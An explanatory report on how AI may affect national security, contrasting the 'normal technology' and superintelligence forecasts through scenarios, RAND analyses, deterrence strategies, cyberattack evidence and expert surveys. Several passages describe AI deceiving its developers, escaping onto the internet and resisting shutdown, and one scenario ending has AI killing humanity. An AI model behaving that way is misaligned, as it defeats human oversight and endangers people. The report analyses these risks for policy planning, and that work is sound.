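# Forecasting AI's Effects on Security: "Normal Technology" or Superintelligence, and How Governments Can Plan While Experts Disagree

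## What do the "normal technology" and "superintelligence" views predict?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do mental work, such as planning, writing software or spotting vehicles in satellite photographs. Governments have to decide now how much AI will matter to their security, but the specialists who advise them disagree. Those who hold the normal technology view expect AI to change the world over decades, roughly as electricity did, with people in charge throughout. Those who hold the superintelligence view think AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive work may arrive within years, and that the balance of power between states, or human control over AI, could then shift abruptly. The best-known statement of each view appeared in April 2025.

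Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all such work, and takeoff is the period in which AI goes from AGI to superintelligence. Diffusion is the spread of a technology, once invented, into use by firms, armies and governments. Specialists roughly agree on what these terms mean but not on the thresholds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions of AGI or similar concepts. One requires AI to do most professions as well as a typical worker, while another requires it to match the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task. A third, "transformative AI", is AI that has changed the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution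 did, whatever its skills.

The "normal technology" view is compatible with powerful AI. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #189* that in October 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released AI solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, using an average of three hours of computing per problem. By mid-November OpenAI had released a new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and its rival Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, which Mowshowitz recommended in *AI #195* for the hardest and most complex tasks. People on both sides of the dispute expect further rapid progress but disagree about what it will lead to and how soon.

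### The normal technology view

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave this view its name in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They use the phrase to describe present AI, to predict its future and to recommend policy. They regard present AI as a tool rather than anything like a separate species. They expect it to remain a tool under human control, and they expect its large economic and social effects to take decades. They say governments should work to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover. They argue that drastic measures against an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so calling AI normal does not limit how much it could eventually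 change.

The prediction depends on separating four steps that are often treated as one. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, the systems that generate text for today's chatbots. Innovation turns methods into products. Adoption is one person's or one firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which use grows. Each step has its own limits on speed, so a sudden advance in methods need not have sudden effects. For example, the benefits of electricity hardly showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners who installed electric power gained little until they redesigned the whole building around the production line, and they also had to change how they hired, trained and supervised workers.

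Where mistakes can do serious harm, safety concerns slow the adoption of AI further. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool from the health-software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Past records include those prescriptions, but a doctor who still needs the warning hasn't written one yet. Because such errors are hard to catch before deployment, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to generally keep spreading slowly in high-consequence work.

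They also call the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. They focus instead on power, the ability to change one's environment, which people have always gained through tools. They therefore compare AI with people who use AI, and expect no large gap between them outside a few areas, such as chess, where speed is decisive. On this basis they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interest, and both predictions can be tested. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of specifying tasks for AI and supervising the results. They accept that AI might speed up progress in AI methods without limit, but think a gradual increase in automation is more likely. Even unlimited speed would not undermine their main argument, because they hold that benefits and harms come mostly from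 deployment.

Two features of the essay limit its use in security planning. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they see as the median outcome but attach no probabilities to it. They also exclude military AI, because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. Applying their timetable to armed forces therefore extends the argument beyond the cases they studied.

Narayanan and Kapoor have spent some effort correcting readers who took "normal" to mean "nothing to see here". In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they reduce their thesis to the claim that a long causal chain runs from a gain in capability to an effect on society, and that people can intervene at many points along it. They add that the effects are hard to foresee, and give AI companions and the mental-health harms of flattering chatbots as developments that surprised most observers. In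 *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan compared AI's scale to that of the Industrial Revolution. He said the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, where AI builds better AI, which then does the same.

### The superintelligence view

The rival forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), depends on that loop. *AI 2027* describes OpenBrain, a fictional American company that trains its AI mainly to speed up AI research and then uses each model to build the next. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI. The team extrapolated trends in computing power and test performance, ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. The forecast is written as a month-by-month narrative, but the team said their goal was predictive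 accuracy.

They measure the loop with a "progress multiplier". If OpenBrain makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would have made in a week and a half without it, the multiplier is 1.5. The multiplier covers the whole research process, including waiting for experiments to finish. It counts only progress from better algorithms, which they estimated made up about half of AI progress at the time, with the rest coming from more computing power. The first major threshold is the superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at such a company can, but much faster and more cheaply. In the story, OpenBrain reaches it in March 2027 and runs 200,000 copies, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. The multiplier rises only to 4, because other parts of research become bottlenecks and extra coding brings diminishing returns.

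The later steps come faster. A summary on the AI 2027 website gives a multiplier for each milestone, and readers can easily convert these into time saved by using the multiplier's definition.

| Milestone in the scenario | Progress multiplier | One week's progress equals, at the unaided pace |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 4 | About a month |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | About six months |
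| Superhuman remote worker | 100 | About two years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | About five years |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | About 38 years |

OpenBrain climbs this ladder within 2027. The multiplier is a relative speed and does not remove physical limits. If ordinary research on a problem would have run into diminishing returns and hard limits after five to ten years, research at a hundred times the speed would reach them in about 18 to 37 days. The scenario separately assumes that AI can get well past human ability before it hits such limits. The story splits into two endings after OpenBrain finds evidence that its AI has deceived it. In one, the company races on and the AI kills humanity. In the other, the company slows down, and the members of a small committee end up directing a superintelligence that obeys them.

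The scenario's dates are uncertain. The team later added a note that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI at publication and that their median estimates were somewhat later. They also thought the progression from research engineer to superhuman at everything could plausibly go up to about five times slower or faster. Eli Lifland, one of the five authors, said in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that adding detail makes a scenario less likely to come true as written but gives other people specific hypotheses to dispute. The superintelligence view's central claim is that automated AI research will produce systems far beyond human ability, so evidence that the research loop stalls would count against it much more than an event missing its predicted month.

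The same team responded directly to Narayanan and Kapoor in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The team says its forecast follows a continuous curve that becomes very steep, with no sudden jump, and does not require the whole economy to adopt AI quickly. The argument depends mostly on adoption by AI companies, the government and the military, a sector that Narayanan and Kapoor set aside. The team considers the slow electrification of factories a poor guide because an AI company can put its latest model to work on research without a new building and with little outside permission. The team also defends the word "superintelligence" by comparing intelligence to size. Size is hard to define at the margins, but a jumbo jet is clearly larger than a person, and the team expects some future AI to exceed human intelligence just as clearly.

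### A capability, its deployment and its effects

People in this exchange are often forecasting different events. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that AGI forecasters tend to conflate. A capability exists when an AI system first has it, probably inside the company that built the system. Deployment comes when people integrate the capability into widely used products or routines. Social transformation begins when AI measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states on a significant scale. Computer scientists usually forecast the existence of a capability, and economists usually forecast the transformation. A researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can both be right.

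The gap can be even wider between people who agree on every technical point. Suppose two analysts both expect a company to build AGI in 2030 and firms to start using it that year. The first expects the economic transformation between 2050 and 2070, because productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity. The second expects it by 2032, because they think AGI will help to redesign workplaces, write the missing software and train the staff. Their forecasts for this third stage are at least 18 years apart.

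We can't tell from history which analyst has the better method. Sarma and colleagues note that software can reach users almost instantly through the internet, that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, and that a sufficiently capable AI might speed up its own deployment. But the Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, which produces text and images, yet all that use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are two years old, but trying a tool is still different from reorganising work around it. The order of the stages also matters for security, because a dangerous capability can do harm before most people have access to it.

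### The range of opinion

Few people hold either view in full. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) sorts opinion into three camps and stresses that many people hold views from more than one.

The "mirage" camp regards AI as overhyped. Its members attribute AI's apparent generality to tests that overstate its abilities, selective demonstrations and the human habit of seeing a mind behind fluent text. They compare AI with cryptocurrencies and point to earlier "AI winters", when funding collapsed after grand promises failed. The "normal technology" camp compares AI with steam and electricity, and focuses on the people and institutions that reorganise themselves around it. The "autonomous power" camp thinks that AI may become an actor in its own right, that its effects may grow steeply within years, and that even well-meaning builders may struggle to control it. Its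 members compare AI with biological evolution and pandemics.

In terms of the three stages, the mirage camp doubts that the capability exists or soon will, while the other two camps argue mainly about what follows once it does. The mathematics results of October 2026 have made the mirage position hard to defend as a general claim about capability. Its warnings about wasted investment, fraud and products that fail in use still apply, because they do not depend on that claim. The Federation's analysts kept the camp in their survey because it cautions against hype, but examined global risks largely through the other two views.

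Some forecasts fall between these two views. The futurist Ramez Naam expects AI to progress faster than almost any earlier technology but doubts there will be a fast takeoff, which he describes as a surge to superintelligence within a year, months or even days. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger than current data suggest just to sustain itself. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

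Narayanan and Kapoor no longer present the debate as a choice between two positions. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) charts people's views on two axes: how seriously they take AI's power to transform society, and how seriously they take the obstacles between a capability and its effects. People who score high on the first and low on the second believe that superintelligence will remove the obstacles. The paper places many heads of AI companies in this group, along with some of the industry's fiercest critics, who share the belief and want to slow AI down because of it. The opposite quadrant contains people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want AI to fit around them. The quadrant described as missing, or at least thinly populated, is for people who score high on both axes, and the three authors have founded a research organisation,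 STABL, to work in it.

In medicine, for example, Kapoor and colleagues accept that superintelligence would not quickly cure nearly all diseases, because clinical trials take years and drug discovery is not the bottleneck. They then ask how regulators could make trials faster, such as by allowing more testing in computer simulation. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they expect the pace of its effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They want institutions to reform so that the change goes well. Making AI systems behave as intended is only one of the defences they list against AI's dangers, and they consider resilience the most neglected.

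They also treat recursive self-improvement as a possibility to measure. Most existing tests use tasks whose results a computer can check, such as code that either runs or fails, and AI has advanced rapidly on these. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on such tasks and on open-ended work, where someone must judge whether a question was worth asking. In their first trials, AI agents wrote research papers, which expert reviewers firmly rejected. The group plans to repeat the trials regularly as models improve.

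## What would each view mean for national and international security?

AI affects security by changing the balance of power between states, the likelihood of war, the spread of dangerous weapons and human control over AI itself. The superintelligence view has fewer steps between AI progress and these effects than the normal technology view does. On the superintelligence view, an AI company automates its own research and its models pull far ahead of everyone else's. The state that controls them, if anyone does, then uses them for hacking, weapons design and intelligence before rivals can respond. Most of this happens inside one company's data centres. On the normal technology view, an army has to turn a better model into a product, test it, buy it, train people to use it and change how it fights. That takes years, and in the meantime rivals can copy the product or find a way to counter it.

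### RAND's five hard problems

In a February 2025 paper, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND described five national security problems that AGI could create. A month later, Mitre presented them to a US Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025). He asked what the government would do if an AI company announced that its next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human programmers.

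Somebody might use advanced AI to build a "wonder weapon", a capability that appears suddenly and decides a conflict. Mitre's example is a cyberattack that finds and exploits so many flaws in an enemy's networks that the enemy cannot respond with a cyberattack of its own. A state with such a weapon would have a strong reason to attack first, and so would a rival that feared it. But the state using the weapon would have to trust something nobody had used in war, and its enemy might still retaliate with missiles.

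AGI could also shift the balance of power without any single weapon. It could change whether forces that hide have the advantage over forces that search, whether a few precise weapons beat many cheap ones, and whether armies do better with central or local command. For example, a navy that has spent heavily on quiet submarines would lose much of its investment if AI could pick out their faint traces in sensor data. Mitre adds that in military history the ability to adopt a technology has mattered more than inventing it first. The balance of power could therefore shift on the normal technology view too.

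AI could also help people with little expertise build weapons. A textbook lists the steps, but an AI "malicious mentor" could explain each one in context and help a beginner who got stuck. Mitre accepts that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is different from building one, though AI agents may take over some of the tasks and other technologies are making the rest easier. The difference is smallest for malicious software, which an AI agent can write and run itself, whereas someone who wants to make a pathogen still needs a laboratory.

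AGI might also become an actor in its own right. Mitre describes a system with advanced programming skills that escapes onto the internet and operates beyond human control. If its objectives differed from what its designers intended, it might resist being turned off, because it could not achieve them once it was off. This problem depends more than the others on the superintelligence view, but some senior officials now take it seriously. Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, spoke of "imminent recursive self-improvement" in a speech covered in Associated Press' *British Spy Chief Warns of AI's 'Catastrophic Risks' and Cyber Disruption Ahead* (2026). She called for mechanisms to stop AI's capabilities from growing faster than people's ability to oversee them.

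The last problem, instability, can arise before AGI exists, and even if it never does, because states act on what they believe about their rivals. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is months from a decisive lead has the same reason to attack as one that is right. In a talk summarised in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Mitre warned that progress on one problem could make another worse. For instance, a government that speeds up its own project for fear of a rival's wonder weapon gives the rival more reason to fear one too.

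### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a plan for dealing with many of the same dangers. Dan Hendrycks directs the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI. They expect that countries will be able to spend money on AI agents to do work that now requires people, so a country's economic strength will depend on how capable its AI is and how many advanced chips it has to run it.

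They also expect AI to make superweapons possible, and they divide these by their effect on nuclear deterrence. A cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a rival's critical infrastructure would give its user "subnuclear dominance", because the rival would still have its nuclear missiles. A "strategic monopoly" would remove the rival's nuclear deterrent as well. AI that could locate every nuclear submarine and mobile launcher would expose them all to attack, and a good enough missile defence would stop any missiles fired by those that survived.

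Their argument for sabotage starts with a state that is losing the race. If its rival builds superintelligence, the rival could lose control of it, which would endanger every country, or keep control and have the losing state at its mercy. Either way, the losing state has reason to stop the project, and it has the means, from covert operations that degrade a training run to physical attacks on data centres. Each power knows this and so holds back from an open bid for dominance.

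Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which any attack would provoke devastating retaliation. They think the leading AI powers are already in this position, but that to keep it stable, governments would need to communicate how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and be more open about what happens in those centres.

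MAIM applies only to states. Against terrorists, Hendrycks and colleagues propose to track AI chips much as governments track fissile material, and to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, from theft. They also want AI companies to detect and block malicious use. The rest of the plan concerns competitiveness and includes making advanced chips domestically, in case a crisis over Taiwan cuts the supply, and bringing AI into the armed forces.

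The comparison with nuclear deterrence is the weakest part of the plan. MAD deters an unmistakable act, a nuclear attack, by threatening punishment afterwards, whereas MAIM requires a state to attack first, in peacetime, based on what it infers about a rival's research. No obvious line separates commercial progress from a bid for dominance, and if AI 2027 is right that progress will be continuous, there may be no single event to react to. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise part of this difficulty. They class preparing cyberattacks on data centres as a "tame" technical problem, but setting escalation thresholds and watching rival projects as "wicked" problems, in which each attempted solution can create new difficulties.

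Detection is also hard. A satellite can photograph a large data centre but not a better training algorithm, which may matter just as much. A government could therefore miss a breakthrough, or attack because it wrongly believes one has happened.

Sabotage might also stop working. A developer can keep copies of its model weights and spread its computing over several sites, and damage to a data centre does not erase what researchers know. The security measures that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend to prevent theft would also make covert sabotage harder. States would then have to rely more on the threat of open attack, and bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start the war that deterrence is meant to prevent.

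Fear of a rising rival can make people consider a preventive attack, but two historical examples count against the idea that states will usually carry one out. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, and both the Soviet Union and China went on to build large arsenals.

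Supporters of MAIM can reply that it describes what frightened states will do whether or not anyone recommends it. This reply is much stronger if superintelligence is close. If AI is a normal technology, an attack on data centres would destroy ordinary economic infrastructure to prevent a monopoly that would not have arisen anyway. Shared danger could also lead to cooperation. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) modelled the race with game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, and found that shared risks such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation.

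### Adoption as the source of power

Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their essay, so the normal technology account of state power has to come mostly from others. The fullest version is the diffusion theory in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. Ding argues that a state's rise depends more on how widely it spreads a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, through its economy than on whether it dominates the newest and fastest-growing industries, as an older theory holds.

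In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in the new chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding credits America's broad base of mechanical engineers, who introduced machine tools and standardised parts to one industry after another. A century later Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. Ding attributes America's continued lead to its training more software engineers and using computers across more of its economy.

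On this theory, a government that wants to know who is ahead in AI should look less at which company has the best model this month and more at how many ordinary engineers, officials and officers can fit a model to their work. In a paper on international security, OpenAI accepts much of the history behind this theory, saying that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic shifts have often affected the balance of power more than particular weapons have. Tanks are a military example. Britain put the first ones on a battlefield in 1916, but in 1940 Germany defeated opponents who had at least as many, largely because it had organised its forces to use them better.

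Ding's evidence comes from three industrial revolutions, and in all of them skilled people were scarce. AI might break the pattern by doing the engineering itself. The state with the best AI would then have the largest supply of engineering labor, and its lead in invention could quickly become a lead in adoption. But if armies still need years to test equipment and retrain their people, Ding's pattern should hold.

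Slower adoption also gives defenders time to use the same tools. A system's owner has its source code, permission to test it and the ability to fix it, all of which an outside attacker usually lacks. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* describes a British project, DROMOS, that used AI to search government code for flaws and found hundreds of potential issues in its pilot. In *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, also expects AI to help detect attacks and automate the response.

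AI could still do serious damage even if it is a normal technology. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a gap between what AI can do and what it does reliably. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, but they took more than two decades because crashes are dangerous and developers could expand testing only gradually. Armies have a harder problem, because they can't rehearse a real war and an enemy will change its behaviour to defeat whatever a system has learned. A military system that does well in exercises may therefore fail abruptly in unfamiliar conditions.

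People may also trust such systems too much. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The system had mistaken the aircraft for missiles, and its operators had very little time to question it. Automated systems can also react to one another faster than people can intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading is thought to have played a part. Regulators responded with new curbs such as circuit breakers, which pause trading, but two hostile armies have no regulator to impose a pause.

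Uneven adoption of AI could itself be dangerous, since a state that expects to fall behind may prefer to go to war before that happens. Even AI that is less than superintelligent can help more people learn harmful skills.

### Which part of the risk changes?

Security analysts often break risk into three factors:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is how often someone attempts an attack, vulnerability is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and consequence is the damage a successful attack does. If a hospital group faces 20 serious attacks a year, one in 20 succeeds, and each success costs £2 million, its expected loss is £2 million a year. If AI makes attacks so cheap that the number rises to 60, the expected loss triples to £6 million, but the group can bring it back to £2 million by improving its defences until only one attack in 60 succeeds.

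Under the normal technology view, threat would generally rise because AI would make attacks cheaper and allow more people to attempt them. Vulnerability would rise or fall depending on how well each organisation adopts AI and maintains its systems. Consequence would change less, and good preparation could reduce it.

People who hold the superintelligence view expect all three factors to rise, possibly together and too fast for defenders to adjust. A wonder weapon would push vulnerability close to 100% for many targets at once, and an AI beyond human control would be a new source of threat. The largest change would be in consequence, which could include one state's permanent dominance or human extinction. Very large consequences can outweigh the other factors. An event that has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year and would cost £100 billion carries an expected loss of £100 million a year,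 far more than the hospital group's expected loss from ordinary attacks. Two analysts can therefore agree about every everyday danger and still reach very different totals for the overall risk.

The formula treats the factors as independent, but attackers look for weak targets, so one organisation's better defences may send them to another. It also needs a number for each consequence, and nobody has a good way to quantify the loss of human control over AI.

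### Cyberattack under both views

Events already allow some comparison of the two views on cyberattacks. In 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre forecast that AI would increase the volume and impact of intrusions in the period to 2027 by improving existing methods "rather than creating novel threat vectors", according to ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*. The centre also expected a growing divide between organisations that kept up and those that fell behind.

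Autumn 2026 largely matched that forecast. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (24 November 2026), by three of the centre's staff, reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. Attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", software made for security testing that directs AI agents through a break-in. According to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026), they combined the frameworks with cheap open models, which anyone can download, or with illegally resold access to other models. The frameworks worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run at scale. But they exploited no new kinds of weakness, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen.

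Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reported that the weaknesses included default or leaked passwords and badly configured systems. In the formula's terms, AI had mainly raised the threat. The vulnerabilities already existed, but fewer attackers had found them.

When one American company tried to meet a ransom demand, the hackers said they were too busy and would return when they had capacity, according to TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'*. Based on Narayanan and Kapoor's account, one would expect human bottlenecks like this.

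These findings support the normal technology view for the attacks that organisations have noticed. Victims are more likely to report attacks by these frameworks, which are noisy and easy to detect, than quieter attacks by a skilled state. The NCSC also warned that future frameworks might be stealthier. AI has also helped find serious new flaws, including two critical ones in a programming language that 70% of the world's websites depend on. Governments and companies rushed to repair those two in late October. Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* reported the repairs alongside an NCSC warning that AI attacks on critical infrastructure were likely by 2028.

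A test in December gave stronger support to people who expect sudden change. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

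Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that a typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168. The model's only instruction was to obtain the credentials for an administrator account in the research part of the network. It ran experiments on the protected services, combined what it learned from different systems and built or repaired its own tools. AISI had not seen such behaviour in its earlier simulated networks. The November attacks applied familiar methods quickly and persistently, but this model devised new techniques against a network that security specialists had hardened.

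The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, no human defenders were watching the network, and a configuration error let the models skip one stage of the break-in. The NCSC's Peter Haigh said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks without human help. Open models trail the leading ones by four to six months, so he expects similar abilities to become freely available during 2027.

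This short delay is a problem for the normal technology view. The safety rules, procurement and retraining that slow AI in hospitals and armies also slow defenders, but criminals can download a model and use it the same day. Haigh advised organisations to fix flaws within hours, and many will find that hard. The NCSC expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defence is not yet mature enough to rely on. Defenders may gain the advantage later, but attackers could do a lot of damage in the meantime if the gap is large. It would be strong evidence for the normal technology view if well-defended organisations kept attackers out even after open models reach this level. Mitre's wonder weapon would look much more plausible if attackers breached many of those organisations at once.

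### The case against a winner-take-all race

The belief that the first country to AGI wins everything can make conflict more likely. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), a RAND paper, argues that an all-out race poses serious risks to the United States. It traces the race to an expectation that the winner's advantage will be both overwhelming and lasting. Both conditions matter, because a large lead that lasts only six months may allow a surprise, but rivals who survive it can catch up. A small lead is ordinary competition even if it lasts for years.

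David Frelinger and Karl Mueller want the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes. They propose making the country's AI industry and infrastructure more resilient and developing ways to counter rivals' fast-changing military AI. They don't propose trying to win the race or slow it down. Their approach is inspired by the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Missile submarines, for example, helped because some would survive any attack, so neither superpower could expect to disarm the other by striking first. Another RAND paper, Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), also makes resilience and risk management central to competition in AI.

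The Rideout strategy conflicts with MAIM. MAIM works only while each side can sabotage the other's AI projects, but Frelinger and Mueller want American projects to be hard to disrupt. Much of their strategy would still be useful if AI turned out to be normal technology, since resilient infrastructure also withstands ordinary attacks and accidents. But it depends on the United States being able to survive and counter whatever a rival builds. The United States could not counter a rival that had a true strategic monopoly, and protection against foreign attack would not help a country that had lost control of its own AI.

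The two views lead to different expectations for five strategic effects.

| Strategic effect | Normal technology view | Superintelligence view |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of power | Shifts over decades towards states that adopt AI widely and well | Could shift within months towards whoever leads in automated AI research |
| Likelihood of war | Rises through brittle systems, overtrust and uneven adoption | Rises sharply if rivals fear permanent defeat and consider a preventive attack |
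| Spread of dangerous weapons | More people gain harmful knowledge, but materials and practical skill still limit them | AI removes more of the practical limits and helps to invent new weapons |
| Cyberattack | More frequent and cheaper attacks, which well-run organisations can mostly resist | New methods could defeat strong defences suddenly and disable a state's ability to reply |
| Human control over AI | People stay in control, and most harm comes from accidents and misuse | AI could pursue unintended goals and resist being turned off |

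## How far apart are the expert estimates?

Forecasts of when AI will match or beat human experts run from 2027 to well after 2050. Estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe run from under 0.1% to about 50%. These ranges overstate the disagreement, because forecasters use different thresholds and deadlines, and some assume that nobody slows AI development. Forecasters still disagree widely after correcting for those differences, especially about the next few years.

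### What a broad panel expects

The most detailed numbers come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey that the Forecasting Research Institute began in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who make forecasts every month. Narayanan is one of the paper's many co-authors. For comparison, the institute also surveys about 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, who are generalists with a measured record of accurate short-term predictions.

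The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports AGI forecasts from LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI. The system must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that such a system existed. If that does happen, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

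People often quote the 2050 figure without its condition. Multiplying the conditional figures by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. By the panel's estimates, then, the chance of AGI passes 50% between 2050 and 2065. These figures are approximate because multiplying two medians doesn't give exactly the median of the panelists' combined answers.

In the same wave, the institute asked how important AI would be by 2040, a question close to the dispute between the two views. It used a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, level 9 is comparable to agriculture, and level 10 to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. They therefore thought AI was as likely to be more important than electricity by 2040 as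 to be about equally important. The superforecasters' averages were almost identical.

LEAP's first wave described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute at first presented this as the probability of rapid progress. But it had asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would eventually choose each scenario as the best match for events. Someone certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would answer 23%, even though they saw no chance of a majority choosing it. Readers pointed out the mistake in comments on the institute's post *Introducing LEAP*, and a blogger who writes as titotal published a full explanation. The institute corrected the post and its report. The AGI question in Wave 8 also depends on the panel's later opinion, but it asks for the chance of a majority, so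 the 80% is a probability.

The panel's dates may also be too late. In Wave 8, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. An Anthropic model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports similar underestimates on other tests.

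### Shorter forecasts from November 2026

On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published forecasts with much earlier dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). All six forecasters think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

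Lifland and colleagues relied most on an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI caused around 80% of the speed-up, but said it would not be surprised by an overall rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a progress multiplier of 1.7. They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, and got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Their forecast is therefore less precise than "2027" suggests, even among people who share most of their assumptions.

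Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He adds that some people's "timelines" refer to the time until a different milestone, the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome.

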